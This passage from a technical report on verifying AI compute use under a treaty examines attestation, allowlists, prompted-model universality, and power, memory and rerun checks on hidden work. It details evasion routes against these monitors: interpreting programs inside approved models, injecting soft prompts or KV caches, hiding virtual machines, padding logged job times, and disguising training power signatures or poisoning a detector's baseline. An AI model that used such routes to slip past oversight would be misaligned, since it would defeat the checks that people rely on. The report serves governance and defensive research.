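Software that never changes becomes unsafe in a different way, as people discover flaws in it. Meta releases a new base image every week to include Linux fixes, and the approval of each image expires after a few weeks. It also publishes a list of withdrawn software every three hours, and each signature on that list expires after 24 hours. The service has two base images, one for the front end and one for the language models, so weekly releases add up to about 100 images a year. If a regulator took a month to review each image, the servers would always be about four releases behind on security fixes.

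### Minimal images

A smaller image takes less time to review. Gloria Z describes the ideal as little more than an operating-system kernel, the application, and a program that starts the other programs. It would have no package manager, command shell or remote login. She would prefer to leave out the kernel too, but the GPU driver needs one.

Meta's image comes fairly close. It has no ordinary network interfaces, engineers can't log in to production machines, and the only extra operating-system kernel modules are the GPU drivers. Engineers can diagnose problems using a small set of fixed commands, which are part of the measured image.

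Interpreters and compilers deserve the closest attention in an allowlist. Much of the popular runtime vLLM is written in Python, so an image that contains vLLM normally also contains a Python interpreter. The interpreter will run any Python file it receives, and its own hash stays the same whichever file it runs. The image therefore has to prevent the interpreter from reading unmeasured files, because otherwise the operator can supply new programs as data.

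### From source code to a hash

Reviewers read source code, but the hardware measures the finished program, so an authority needs proof that the two correspond. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file. Gloria Z explains that this requires fixing the exact version of every tool, library and script. Few projects manage it completely, because details of the individual build often end up in the compiled file. A common alternative is for the authority to trust a service, such as GitHub Actions, to compile the program and sign a statement about where it came from.

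WhatsApp's images were not reproducible at the time of the audit, and engineers had compiled some parts by hand. Hess and colleagues judged that a single Meta engineer could have introduced malicious code with little chance that anyone, including Meta's own security staff, would ever discover it. Meta has since automated its builds and begun recording the source or hash of each part. It also based the language-model image on the open-source vLLM. Outsiders still can't rebuild the whole image and compare it with the one in use.

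Reproducible builds would be more valuable under a treaty than they are to Meta's users, because the operator might be hiding something. The verifier could compile the software on its own computers instead of trusting files the operator built.

### Code that the verifier may not read

Some code will stay secret. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* argues that companies sharing a confidential model do not usually need to read each other's source code. They can instead agree on signed files, measured builds, permitted network connections, logging rules and the conditions for releasing keys. For more demanding uses, it suggests source review, an outside audit or evidence from reproducible builds.

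This works for business partners because each has some reason to trust the other's software. NVIDIA states that the arrangement does not protect against a malicious image from the model's provider or against vulnerable inference code. Under an allowlist, the image might come from the party the verifier suspects. Unless someone independent has read the code, a matching hash shows only that the code has not changed.

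An operator who wants to keep code secret could show it under a confidentiality agreement to an auditor both sides accept. Meta does something similar with its model files, which only selected security partners may examine. Alternatively, the verifier could leave the secret program unapproved and rerun a sample of the declared work with its own software.

NVIDIA's closed firmware and libraries are a separate difficulty because even an operator willing to disclose everything couldn't give a verifier the source code, which belongs to NVIDIA. The parties would need NVIDIA's cooperation and would still have to trust its signing keys.

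### Systems that already approve a whole stack

Several companies run AI services in which the user's software checks the whole stack before sending any data. Gloria Z notes that Apple, Google, Meta and Tinfoil all use a similar design, in which the user's software verifies an attestation report and then opens an encrypted connection to the TEE.

Meta decides what to release for its system and submits the hash of each release to a public log run by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. Cloudflare timestamps and signs the entry. The app rejects a server if any required item is missing from the log, out of date or withdrawn. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), from a second audit of the service, mentions that the log includes hashes of the prompts given to the language model.

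Cloudflare records what Meta released without judging whether it is good. The log is meant to stop Meta from secretly running a special version for some users, since researchers can obtain and examine the logged programs. An allowlist, by contrast, would need a signer who judges the software. Hess and colleagues also point out that the log depends on one central party being honest, and Meta had not changed this by the end of their review.

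Apple's Private Cloud Compute is stricter about which programs can run. In the design Apple published in 2024, the servers use Apple's own chips and run only code that Apple has signed for them. They can't compile or load new code while running. Apple publishes the software images for researchers, and a user's device sends data only to servers whose measurements appear in a public log. The design shows that a large AI service can work without accepting new programs after launch, at least when one company makes the chips, the operating system and the runtime.

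| System | What it admits | Who approves it | How outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp's AI service | Logged images, applications, models and prompts | Meta, with Cloudflare recording the hashes | The app verifies attestation, and researchers can examine the programs |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Programs signed for Apple's servers | Apple | Devices compare measurements with a public log, and researchers can examine the images |
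| Google's private AI service | Google's measured software | Google | The user's software verifies attestation |
| Tinfoil | Its measured software and the weights named in a published configuration | Tinfoil | The customer's software verifies attestation |
| iPhone apps | Programs with a signature that leads back to Apple | Apple | Apple's review is mostly private |

These AI services are good evidence that companies can measure a whole stack, keep it up to date and still serve many users. They are much weaker evidence that the method would restrain an unwilling operator, because Meta and the others chose these restrictions to win users' trust. Meta also paid auditors to find the gaps and then fixed the serious ones.

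The services also depend on the user's ability to withhold data. If one of Meta's servers fails attestation, the app doesn't send it any messages, but the server's GPUs still work and Meta can use them for something else. An operator training a forbidden model on its own data doesn't need data from users, so a failed attestation would have no effect on it unless a verifier were monitoring the results or the chip itself stopped.

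Phones are a better test in this respect because some owners want to run software that the manufacturer forbids. An iPhone normally won't run apps without a valid signature, and its owner can't simply turn off the check. The restriction has held for most people most of the time, although determined users have broken it on many versions of iOS. Android is looser because developers can sign their own apps, so the signature mainly identifies the developer.

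But Apple signs programs, not weights. A signed iPhone app that contains a general-purpose runtime can download a new language model and run it.

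## Limiting what may be fed to an approved model

An operator who can't load a new model may still be able to run unapproved programs on the approved one, because a language model can carry out programs it receives as data, as a Python interpreter does. Suppose an authority has fixed the weights, kernels, launch order and runtime, so that the operator controls only the input. The operator can still write a program in the prompt and ask the model to work through it step by step. Every hash and launch would match the approved list, whatever the program was.

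### How a language model can run any program

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, proved that a prompted language model can in principle run any program. They start from a Lag system, a simple model of computation that the logician Hao Wang described in 1963. It consists of a string of symbols and a list of rules. At each step, the system finds the rule that matches the first few symbols, adds that rule's output to the end of the string, and deletes the first symbol. Under the rule "ab → d", for example, the string abc becomes bcd.

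A language model similarly reads text and adds a token to the end. But it normally reads the latest text, whereas a Lag system reads the oldest. Schuurmans and colleagues therefore put a simple loop around the model. The loop gives the model two symbols from the front of the string, appends the reply to the end, and moves forward one symbol. The string works as a queue, so the model eventually reads all of it, however long it is.

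They also needed a list of rules that could run any program. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine whose description is on its tape. Schuurmans and colleagues translated a small universal machine, with 15 states and two tape symbols, into a Lag system with 2,027 rules and 262 symbols. Sixteen of the rules output two symbols, which lets the string grow, and the rest output one.

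Finally, they gave Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, a single system prompt (text placed at the start of every request) that listed the rules. They tested it on all 2,027 rules, and it gave the right output each time. Every step of every program uses one of these rules, so the tests cover any program the system could run.

*Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) repeats the proof with a shorter list of 1,857 rules. The group had already done this with a later version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, but outsiders can't check that result because the version is no longer available. The group therefore used a Llama 4 model with open weights, and found a working system prompt by automated trial and error.

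They also showed that a network needs no training to be universal. A network with random weights can't follow written instructions, so they left its weights unchanged and trained two helper networks, one to turn each symbol into a vector (a list of numbers) and the other to turn the random network's output back into a symbol. They tried 30 sets of random weights for each of three types of network, and every one carried out all 1,857 rules once the vectors had 64 numbers.

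Anything these systems learned about the rules is in the translation, so the experiment shows how much a fixed network can do when someone chooses its inputs carefully. Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training makes a model more "programmable", meaning that it is easier to find an input that produces a desired behaviour, but that training doesn't make a model universal. An authority therefore can't avoid the problem by approving only non-universal models.

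### What the proofs assume

The string has to be able to grow without limit. No real machine can provide that, but ordinary computers have the same limitation, so it matters little in practice. It matters more that the string lies outside the model's context, and that something has to store it and run the loop. A strict runtime that accepts a prompt and returns an answer has no such loop. An operator could keep the string on another computer and send each step as a separate request, but that computer could probably run the program much faster by itself.

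The proofs also assume greedy decoding, in which the runtime always picks the token with the highest score. Many services pick at random among the likely tokens instead. Even with greedy decoding, real servers can give different answers to the same request, as the earlier experiment with 80 different outputs showed.

This matters because the model has to follow every rule exactly, for a very large number of steps. In the 2024 construction, moving the Turing machine one place along its tape takes the following number of steps, where n is the length of the string:

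one place to the left: 2n

one place to the right: n(n − 1)² + 3n

Moving right is slow because each rule changes a symbol according to the symbol after it, so information passes easily only to the left. With a string of 100 symbols, a move left takes 200 steps and a move right takes 980,400. If the model made one random mistake per million steps, a single move right would have a 62% chance of going wrong.

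A model can also be universal without being a practical way around a treaty. Schuurmans and colleagues prove that the same loop makes even a 4-gram model universal, and a 4-gram model is just a table that gives the next word for each combination of three previous words. To judge whether interpretation is a real threat to an allowlist, a designer has to know how much computation it requires.

### The cost of interpretation

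A model with 70 billion weights uses about 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP for each token. Suppose that the operator gets one useful operation out of each token, for example by having the model multiply two small numbers and write down the result. Take the fine-tuning job from earlier, which needs 4.2 × 10^18 operations before rounding:

(4.2 × 10^18) × (1.4 × 10^11) ≈ 5.9 × 10^29 FLOP

With 10,000 GPUs at 10^15 FLOP/s each, this would take nearly 1,900 years, whereas doing the job directly would take less than half a second.

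One useful operation per token is an overestimate. In the Lag system, each symbol is two tokens long, so a single move to the right on a string of 100 symbols takes about two million tokens of output, and multiplying two numbers takes many moves. Asking the model to do the arithmetic in plain text takes far fewer tokens, but most products still take several tokens to write.

If an operator somehow hid 10^24 FLOP of interpretation, the draft treaty's entire limit for a new model, the operator would get about 7 × 10^12 useful operations, which one GPU can do directly in seven milliseconds.

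Small programs still take little compute. At one step per token, a program with a million steps takes 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP, or about six minutes of one GPU's time at 40% utilisation. In practice it would take longer, since a single conversation at 30 tokens per second needs about nine hours to produce a million tokens. A scheme meant to block every unapproved program therefore fails, but one meant to stop large unapproved workloads loses almost nothing, because any laptop can run a million simple steps in a fraction of a second.

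The calculation applies only to work that is foreign to the model, such as running a different neural network. When a user asks the approved model to translate a document or write code, nearly all of its arithmetic is useful. For example, it could write training data for a forbidden model at its normal speed. Whether that is acceptable depends on the content of the requests, which checks on weights or programs do not cover.

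### Models built to be interpreters

Smaller models use less compute per token, so a small model designed as an interpreter would be more of a problem than a large chatbot. Researchers have built several such interpreters, partly to find out what transformers can do.

Turkcan (2026), in *Loom*, worked out the weights of such a model by hand, without any training. The model has 4.7 million weights in eight layers and runs programs compiled from C. Each pass through the layers carries out one instruction. One layer fetches the instruction, the next reads the numbers it refers to, and others do steps such as subtracting and writing the result to memory. The program and its data are in the model's input, so the weights are the same for every program. The programs include a Snake game with 210 instructions and a Sudoku solver with 284.

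Loom is a very limited computer, with room for only 928 instructions and 64 one-byte numbers in its standard configuration. Each pass processes all 1,024 input columns, so running it as ordinary matrix multiplication takes about 10^10 FLOP per instruction. Turkcan also describes an interpreter by Tzamos for WebAssembly, a compact code format that web browsers run. The interpreter is a transformer with only seven layers and vectors of 36 numbers, and it receives its programs as ordinary input tokens.

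A transformer can also learn to be an interpreter. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, designed a small programming language called MicroPy and trained a model with 59.5 million weights to run randomly generated MicroPy programs one step at a time. They then tested it on programs written by people, including binary multiplication and a solver for logic puzzles. It predicted every token correctly, even though these programs took up to 7,552 lines of working and the training examples had at most 128. The model relied on outside software to delete each finished piece of working so that the rest would fit within its window of 4,096 tokens.

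The table shows how long the fine-tuning job would take on the same 10,000 GPUs at peak speed if each token or pass did one useful operation. The figure for the WebAssembly interpreter assumes that its layers have the usual proportions, which would give it about 100,000 weights.

| Method | FLOP per useful operation | Time for the fine-tuning job |
|---|---|---|
| Running the job directly | 1 | 0.4 seconds |
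| WebAssembly interpreter | 2 × 10^5 | 1 day |
| MicroPy model | 1.2 × 10^8 | 1.6 years |
| Loom | 10^10 | 130 years |
| Chatbot with 70 billion weights | 1.4 × 10^11 | 1,900 years |

The real times would all be much longer than these estimates. MicroPy has no built-in arithmetic, for example, so it has to multiply two numbers bit by bit, using many tokens for each bit. Very small models also leave most of a GPU idle. But a factor of 200,000 is much less reassuring than a factor of 140 billion, so an authority shouldn't sign a model without knowing what its developer built it to do.

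An interpreter or calculator could also be part of an otherwise normal model. Sah (2026), in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, added exact arithmetic circuits to two existing language models by calculating the new weights directly. The circuits had less than 0.06% as many nonzero weights as the models, and answered 99.2% and 100% of six-digit problems correctly. The models kept their ordinary language abilities. An operator who added such circuits after approval would change the hash. But if the developer added them before approval, the authority would sign them as part of the model, and might not notice them if it tested only language skills.

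### Inputs that are not text

Loading unapproved numbers into the approved model takes much less computation than interpreting a program in text. Software can bypass the embedding layer, which turns text into vectors, and supply vectors that don't correspond to any token. These vectors are called a soft prompt. *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) describes a related method, in which software supplies the model's internal values for several made-up positions before the user's text. The weights stay frozen, and training adjusts only these prefix values until the model does a task well. In practice, the prefix can be a ready-made section of the KV cache.

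Embeddings and KV caches supplied as inputs can carry much more information than the 17 bits of a text token. In a typical model with 70 billion weights, an embedding has 8,192 numbers, or 131,072 bits at 16 bits each. The model's KV cache might store 2,048 numbers for each token in each of 80 layers, or 328 kilobytes per token. A supplied cache with 1,000 positions could hold 328 megabytes of learned values.

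*Program-as-Weights*, the system of small adapters for a frozen model, originally supplied caches instead. Zhang and colleagues compared the two using the same amount of training. On their test tasks, plain instructions got 9.8% right, a supplied cache with 64 positions got 50.4%, an adapter of the same size got 56.5%, and a larger adapter got 65.7%. The cache therefore gave most of the benefit of an adapter without changing any weights or adding anything to the computation graph.

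The tasks in this test came from an AI model. The system did less well on 1,618 tasks submitted by users, where the small model with adapters scored 50.7%, about the same as a model more than 50 times its size that was given plain instructions. The adapters still greatly change what a set of approved weights can do, and the file for each task is only 23 megabytes.

### What a prefix can't do

A prefix is weaker than an adapter for a reason that Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, worked out. In an attention layer, each token divides its attention among the tokens before it, and the layer adds up their values in those shares. A prefix position takes a share, α, and contributes its own value, v:

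new output = (1 − α) × old output + α × v

Suppose a token gives 60% of its attention to one word and 40% to another. If a prefix takes half the attention, the two words get 30% and 20%. The ratio is still three to two, and no prefix can change it in that layer. The prefix can only push the output in the direction of its own value vector. But an adapter can change the calculation that sets the ratio.

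In a workshop version of the paper, Petrov and colleagues concluded that prefixes can bring out or combine skills a model already has, but "cannot learn tasks requiring new attention patterns". In the later conference version, they wrote only that prefixes "may not" be able to learn such tasks. The more cautious wording seems right, because the formula describes a single layer. A prefix that changes one layer's output also changes the next layer's input, so attention there can shift too.

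*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports experiments in which prefixes considerably changed language models' attention, with larger changes when the prefix was long compared with the user's text. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since a prefix that takes most of the attention changes the overall pattern even if the ratios of attention between the other words stay the same. The prefixes in these experiments still performed badly.

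Most of the other theorems that seem to show prefixes can do anything let the mathematician choose the weights. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proves that there is a single transformer that can efficiently compute any computable function, given the right prompt, but the proof constructs that transformer specially. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) shows that a suitably constructed transformer can approximate a broad class of functions from its prompt alone. It also shows that, for a one-layer transformer whose weights are already fixed, there are small sets of examples that no soft prompt can make it reproduce. According to a survey, *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), a later universality proof needs only one attention head, but it doesn't show that training could find the right prefix.

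Two papers have results that don't depend on specially chosen weights. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) shows that soft prompts can steer even untrained transformers towards a chosen function. In *Fixed Universal Transformers*, Liu, Andoni and Hsu (2026) proved that a transformer with almost any random weights can exactly reproduce any smaller one, if the user may replace the larger model's embedding table. Their proof covers a simplified transformer that has only attention layers.

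However, Liu and colleagues showed that any method that works by copying the target's attention, as theirs does, needs vectors with more than H^(L/2) numbers, where H is the number of attention heads per layer and L is the number of layers. For a model with 64 heads and 80 layers, that is more than 10^72 numbers per vector, while real models of this size have 8,192. An operator therefore has no practical way to use the theorem to turn one large approved model into another.

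Experiments on small trained models also suggest that prefixes have limits. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) describes a model trained to predict flips of coins with every possible bias. The researchers tried to adapt it to predict flips when there were only two kinds of coin. A prompt can make such a model predict as if the bias is probably near some value, but not as if it must be one of two values. Soft prompts did consistently better than text, but they couldn't make the model's predictions optimal. Changing the weights allowed more flexibility.

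Nobody has measured how far a supplied cache could push a frontier model towards a forbidden ability. The theory suggests that prefixes are best at bringing out abilities the model already has. If the approved model has dangerous knowledge and its safety training merely makes it refuse, bringing that knowledge out may be all the operator wants. An authority should therefore treat supplied caches and embeddings as it treats adapters, and reject any it hasn't approved.

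### Restrictions and what they cost users

The simplest restriction is to accept only text tokens, which the approved runtime converts into embeddings. At 17 bits per token, passing a 23-megabyte adapter file through the prompt would take about 11 million tokens, and the approved graph would process them as text rather than use them as weights.

Theory also supports this restriction. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, studied "hard" prompts, which consist of ordinary tokens. They proved that for some sets of questions, no fixed transformer can produce every possible set of answers from hard prompts of reasonable length. Other researchers have shown that soft prompts, by contrast, can make a model memorise any finite set of answers. Yu, Liu and colleagues also proved that finding the best hard prompt is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently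 in every case, although people routinely find useful prompts.

Text-only input would rule out images and sound, which many people now use. The runtime could admit images through an approved encoder, a network that turns pixels into embeddings. But an uncompressed image of a million pixels carries 24 million bits, as much as 1.4 million tokens, and an operator could choose the pixels to produce particular embeddings. The encoder limits which embeddings are possible, but not necessarily to harmless ones. Users of systems like *Program-as-Weights* would lose even more, because they would need a model that takes up about 50 times as much memory to do the same tasks from text alone.

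A ban on outside caches makes a service more expensive to run but doesn't remove features. Services often save the KV cache of a long document so that the model doesn't have to process the document again for each question. Processing 100,000 tokens with a 70-billion-weight model takes at least 1.4 × 10^16 FLOP, or 35 seconds of one GPU's time at 40% utilisation. The service can still avoid most of this repeated work if the approved runtime signs each cache it creates and accepts only caches with its own signature. Users could then no longer bring a cache from another provider or an unapproved machine.

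Limits on length are less useful than they look because they restrict only how much information each request can contain. Restricting the amount of computation requires a limit on the total number of tokens. The system prompt for the 2,027 rules needs at least 12,000 tokens, so a lower length limit would block that method. But the MicroPy model worked within 4,096 tokens because outside software kept deleting its finished work. An operator can also split a long computation into many short requests.

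Short limits may make some tasks harder, however. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) proves that a prompt of length proportional to

ε^(−p/(2β))

is enough to approximate a function of p variables with error ε, where β measures how smooth the function is. With p = 8 and β = 1, making the error ten times smaller takes a prompt 10,000 times as long under this bound. Yu and colleagues found that very short prompts seldom help a model with a long task, but also that extremely long ones can swamp the question, so that the model gives the same answer to different questions. Their advice is to keep the prompt's length proportional to the length of the answers. Honest users would feel a tight limit first, because lawyers, programmers and scientists often give models hundreds of pages at once.

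Logging lets a verifier check the other restrictions, although it doesn't prevent anything itself. A text log is small. At four bytes per token, a server that processes 3,000 tokens per second would record about a gigabyte a day. The verifier can rerun a sample, and the logged text alone won't reproduce the answers if an operator has secretly supplied a cache. Naive large-scale interpretation would also be easy to spot, because the log would contain millions of requests that begin with the same table of rules and differ only in the last few tokens. A careful operator could disguise this by varying the wording, but that would somewhat reduce speed and accuracy.

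Users would lose privacy, since prompts contain medical questions, trade secrets and unpublished code. As with memory snapshots, the operator could hand over only hashes and reveal just the requests that the verifier picks at random. Some users' text would still reach an inspector, or at least an inspector's software inside a TEE. Services that promise never to store conversations couldn't operate under such a rule.

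Code tools need a separate rule because they eliminate the overhead of interpretation. Many AI products let the model write a program that an ordinary processor then runs at full speed. This hardly matters if the tool runs on a CPU that the scheme doesn't cover, since the operator could run the same program there without the model. But if the tool can reach the covered GPUs, the model's program could launch kernels or load weights like any other software.

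The runtime should keep code tools in a separate environment with no access to the GPU driver, and return their results to the model only as logged text. Most users who want a spreadsheet analysed or a web page built would notice no difference. Engineers who use AI agents to train models or tune kernels would have to do that work on other machines, or wait for somebody to approve each program the agent writes.

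## Showing that nothing else ran on the chips

An operator can avoid these restrictions by leaving the approved service unchanged and running other work in another virtual machine on the same server. Each check described so far covers only one virtual machine.

Suppose the hypervisor gives six of a server's eight GPUs to a virtual machine with approved weights, kernels and runtime, and the other two to a second virtual machine that runs whatever the operator likes. The first machine's attestation report will be accurate, but neither it nor the GPUs' own reports will show what the second machine is doing, which Gloria Z calls "the gaping hole in this plan".

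The operator could also run the approved machine all day and a different one at night. Or the data centre could be a mixed cluster, in which only some chips take part in the scheme. By the earlier estimate, 100 GPUs, 1% of a 10,000-GPU cluster, could reach the draft treaty's ceiling for a new model in less than a year.

Baker and colleagues separate accounting for known data centres from searching for hidden ones. No check on a known chip can reveal a hidden data centre, so the search depends more on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. The methods below are for chips whose location the verifier knows.

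### Counting every job

The signed workload certificates that Baker and colleagues propose reveal a hidden job only if the verifier can tell that a certificate is missing. The chip therefore adds one to a counter whenever it starts a job and includes the number in that job's certificate. If the operator hands over certificates 1041, 1042 and 1044, the verifier asks for 1043. The operator might instead withhold the newest certificates, so the verifier also asks the chip to sign its current count together with a fresh random number. Because the counter belongs to the chip, a job from a second virtual machine would raise it too.

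The chip must therefore not start any job without counting it, and the operator must be unable to reset the counter. Current chips don't offer this. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, point out that even the H100 has no sealed log, and whoever controls the host computer can reset or forge the GPU's counters. Designers would also have to decide what counts as a job. If one certificate covers a month-long session, the operator can hide extra kernels in it, but a certificate for every kernel would require about 30,000 signatures per second in the earlier inference example. Numbering every job also wouldn't expose a certificate that describes forbidden work as something else.

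Without such a counter, the verifier can demand fresh attestation at unpredictable times. Each response has to combine the virtual machine's report with the GPU's, so that a machine can't pass the check for a GPU it doesn't have. The deadline for responding has to be too short for an operator running other software to restart the approved software.

Timing makes a surprising difference here. The fine-tuning job from earlier would occupy eight GPUs for 22 minutes. If the verifier contacts all eight at the same random moment once an hour, it has a 37% chance of catching the job. If it picks a separate random moment for each GPU, the chance rises to 97%:

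1 − (1 − 22/60)^8 ≈ 0.97

The evidence would be a wrong measurement or a late answer. Servers also crash for ordinary reasons, so one late answer wouldn't prove much.

In a mixed cluster, the chips could check one another before opening a connection. Each would request the other's attestation report and refuse to share an encryption key if the report is missing or shows unapproved software. Large training runs need fast connections among thousands of chips, so this would stop an operator from adding covered chips to a forbidden run. The refused connections would appear in the chips' logs. But chips outside the scheme could still work with each other, and a job that fits on one server needs no outside connection.

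### Adding up the computing

In compute accounting, the verifier works out how much computing the chips could have done, subtracts the declared work and asks the operator to explain the rest. The simplest unit is the chip-hour. A data centre with 10,000 GPUs has 240,000 chip-hours a day, so if the log covers 228,000 of them, the operator has to account for the other 12,000.

Even if a log shows no idle time, the operator can hide work by overstating how long the declared work takes. If the log allows 60 minutes for a batch of requests that well-written kernels finish in 54, the GPU has six free minutes every hour. Re-running the batch exposes this only if the verifier's software is as fast as the operator's best. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best achievable speed of a workload as an open problem. They also discuss accounting for duplicated operations, which matters because a chip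 may have computed the answer to a repeated request once and reused it.

A power meter gives an independent total, since every operation uses energy, and the verifier can own the meter. The difficulty is converting energy into operations. Kimpson and colleagues measured this on A100s, an earlier generation of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs. Multiplying 16-bit numbers took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation, depending mostly on the numbers. A picojoule is a trillionth of a joule. An honest run on costly data can therefore use the same energy as a run on cheap data with hidden work added. The most that could be hidden is

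hidden operations = ((2.19 − 1.10) × declared operations + uncertain overhead) / 0.51

The overhead is the energy, in picojoules, that the card uses apart from arithmetic, and 0.51 is the lowest energy assumed for a hidden operation. Hidden work must also fit into the time that declared work leaves free. In the worst case, declared work fills 42% of the GPU's capacity, and the meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of that capacity. This can exceed 100% because hidden work may use 8-bit numbers, which an A100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

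This is the theoretical limit when everything favours the cheater at once. In tests, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41% of capacity without raising the total energy above what an honest run could use. They also calculated how far the limit falls as the verifier learns or assumes more. The last two columns of the table apply their percentages to the jobs discussed earlier. The times assume that the same share holds for every GPU and that every hidden operation is useful, so they are the shortest possible.

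| What the verifier can rely on, cumulatively | Hidden work it can't exclude | Fine-tuning job on 8 A100s | 10^24 FLOP on 10,000 A100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| The meter and the declared number format | 116% | 24 minutes | 3 days |
| Energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it | 34% | 1.4 hours | 11 days |
| Hidden operations cost as much as those in a real language model | 7.1% | 6.6 hours | 52 days |
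| The card was in use throughout, never cold | 5.9% | 7.9 hours | 63 days |

The second row is already optimistic because it assumes the verifier knows the chip's clock speed, which nobody has a deployable way to observe from outside. Without that knowledge, the limit stays near 100%. A trusted direct reading of the overhead would lower the limit in the last row to 3%.

If a data centre with 10,000 A100s has accounted for about 94% of its capacity, the remaining 5.9% could still do 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP in a day. That is enough for about 3,800 of the fine-tuning jobs or 230 million answers of 500 tokens. The operator could spread this hidden work thinly across all the GPUs, so none would have to be left visibly idle.

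### Recognising the work from its electrical signature

Small jobs may be easier to notice by their pattern than by their total. Kimpson also ran the detector of undeclared work continuously. It caught all 188 episodes of training that alternated with declared inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The test used a single H200 running one small model, and it didn't include an operator who adjusts the disguise to evade the detector.

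The method depends on the recordings of declared work, and Kimpson shows two ways they can go wrong. When the recordings left out a kind of declared work, the monitor raised an alarm almost continuously while that work ran, so the mistake would be obvious. Training that gets into the recordings is harder to notice. Adding 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm threshold made the monitor miss one kind of hidden training. It still detected ordinary training, so a simple test would have suggested that it was working. Inspectors therefore need to supervise the recording and then test the monitor with hidden work that closely resembles the declared work.

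One power meter for a whole data centre would be easier to install. Large training runs alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, which makes the power draw rise and fall. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, searched for this rhythm in simulated data. With a 1% false-alarm rate, they detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings. The best of eight disguises hid training in 73% of the five-minute periods, but they still caught at least 87% of disguised runs over a full day. In small experiments, training with this disguise took roughly two to four times as much computing.

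This method would miss small jobs by design. Even when the operator is innocent, the simulated data centre always runs four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs in the background, which share a tenth of the peak power. Other work with a similar rhythm can also set off the alarm.

Rahman and Tajdari detected training from the GPU's built-in readings, which give a closer view of each chip. Their detector was 98.2% accurate overall, but its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised jobs. It also wrongly flagged 3.06% of the runs that weren't training. At that rate, checking 10,000 GPUs that weren't training once a day would give inspectors about 306 false alarms to investigate daily. The detector identifies only training, so it would miss an unapproved model answering questions. The readings also come from the operator's own machine, and Rahman and Tajdari assume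 that special hardware stops the operator from changing them.

### Filling the memory

A hidden model has to be stored somewhere, so a verifier can try to leave no room for it. Monfared and colleagues filled 60 of an H100's 80 gigabytes with random data. They sent the GPU a fresh random number at unpredictable moments and had it compute a hash that depended on that number and the stored data. The calculation reads the data in an unpredictable order, so the GPU can't compute the hash beforehand. When the data was in the server's ordinary memory instead of the GPU's, the hash took over 350 milliseconds longer.

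A language model with 72 billion weights left too little room for the test data, and the resulting delay revealed that the model was running. The test used little extra power and barely slowed the permitted model. But Monfared and colleagues don't give error rates, and they leave choosing a time limit for each type of hardware to future work.

Random data takes up space that an honest service needs. Gloria Z's version requires a calculation on the approved weights, which have to be in memory anyway. The verifier would still have to fill the rest, perhaps with random data or with the KV caches of logged conversations, which it can recompute. Small gaps also matter, because the 20 gigabytes left over in the experiment could hold a model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each. Even full memory doesn't show that the processor is doing permitted work with the data stored there.

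The verifier can directly test the processor of any GPU that the operator declares idle. Monfared and colleagues set puzzles that require large matrix multiplications, and an H100 took longer to solve them when it was also running a language model. The test would miss a job that runs between puzzles. Running puzzles continuously uses a lot of power and slows down honest work, so it suits idle GPUs better than busy ones.

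### Re-running a sample of declared work

This accounting assumes that the declared work took place, but an operator could fill the log with invented requests and use the time for something else. The verifier can test the log by rerunning part of it. As with the prompt logs, the operator first hands over hashes, then reveals only the entries that the verifier picks, in this case to a trusted machine that reruns them. Gloria Z describes a version that starts from the data centre's encrypted traffic. The verifier picks a packet and the operator has to show which logged job it belongs to, which can also catch answers sent out without a log entry.

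If a fraction p of the entries is false, the chance that k random samples include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)^k

In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) calculates that 3,200 samples give a 96% chance of finding a false log entry when one entry in a thousand is false. The size of the log hardly affects this chance, so a fixed number of checks works even for a very large service. But if only one entry in a million is false, the chance falls to 0.3%.

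Hardware randomness complicates the comparison, as the earlier test with 80 different outputs showed. The main cause is rounding, which makes a sum depend on the order of addition. If a chip keeps only three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s together first and then adding the 8 to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The order of addition depends on the kernels, the type of GPU and the batch size, which is the number of requests the GPU processes together.

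Cankaya found that most of this variation disappears if the operator records the GPU type, software versions, weights, batch size and division of the model among GPUs. When these stayed the same, ordinary inference software gave bit-for-bit identical results, except with some kernels for compressed weights, which add numbers in whatever order they become ready. Cankaya also wrote a program for ordinary CPUs that exactly reproduced the results that a model with 4 billion weights gave on several types of NVIDIA GPU, so a verifier doesn't need the same GPUs as the operator. Reproducing 3,200 requests a day to a much larger model would take about three server CPUs for the raw arithmetic, though Cankaya expects the real requirement to be at least ten times higher.

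An exact check can reveal some undeclared work. If the GPU processes one secret request alongside four logged ones, the batch size is five instead of four, which often changes the rounding in the logged answers. The signal isn't reliable, because some batch sizes give the same result, and batch size had no effect in Cankaya's tests for prompts above about 4,000 tokens. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, uses kernels that give the same result for any batch size, which would remove the signal. Cankaya suggests that a scheme could require kernels whose results vary with batch size. Even then, a separate job that runs between two batches wouldn't change the logged answers.

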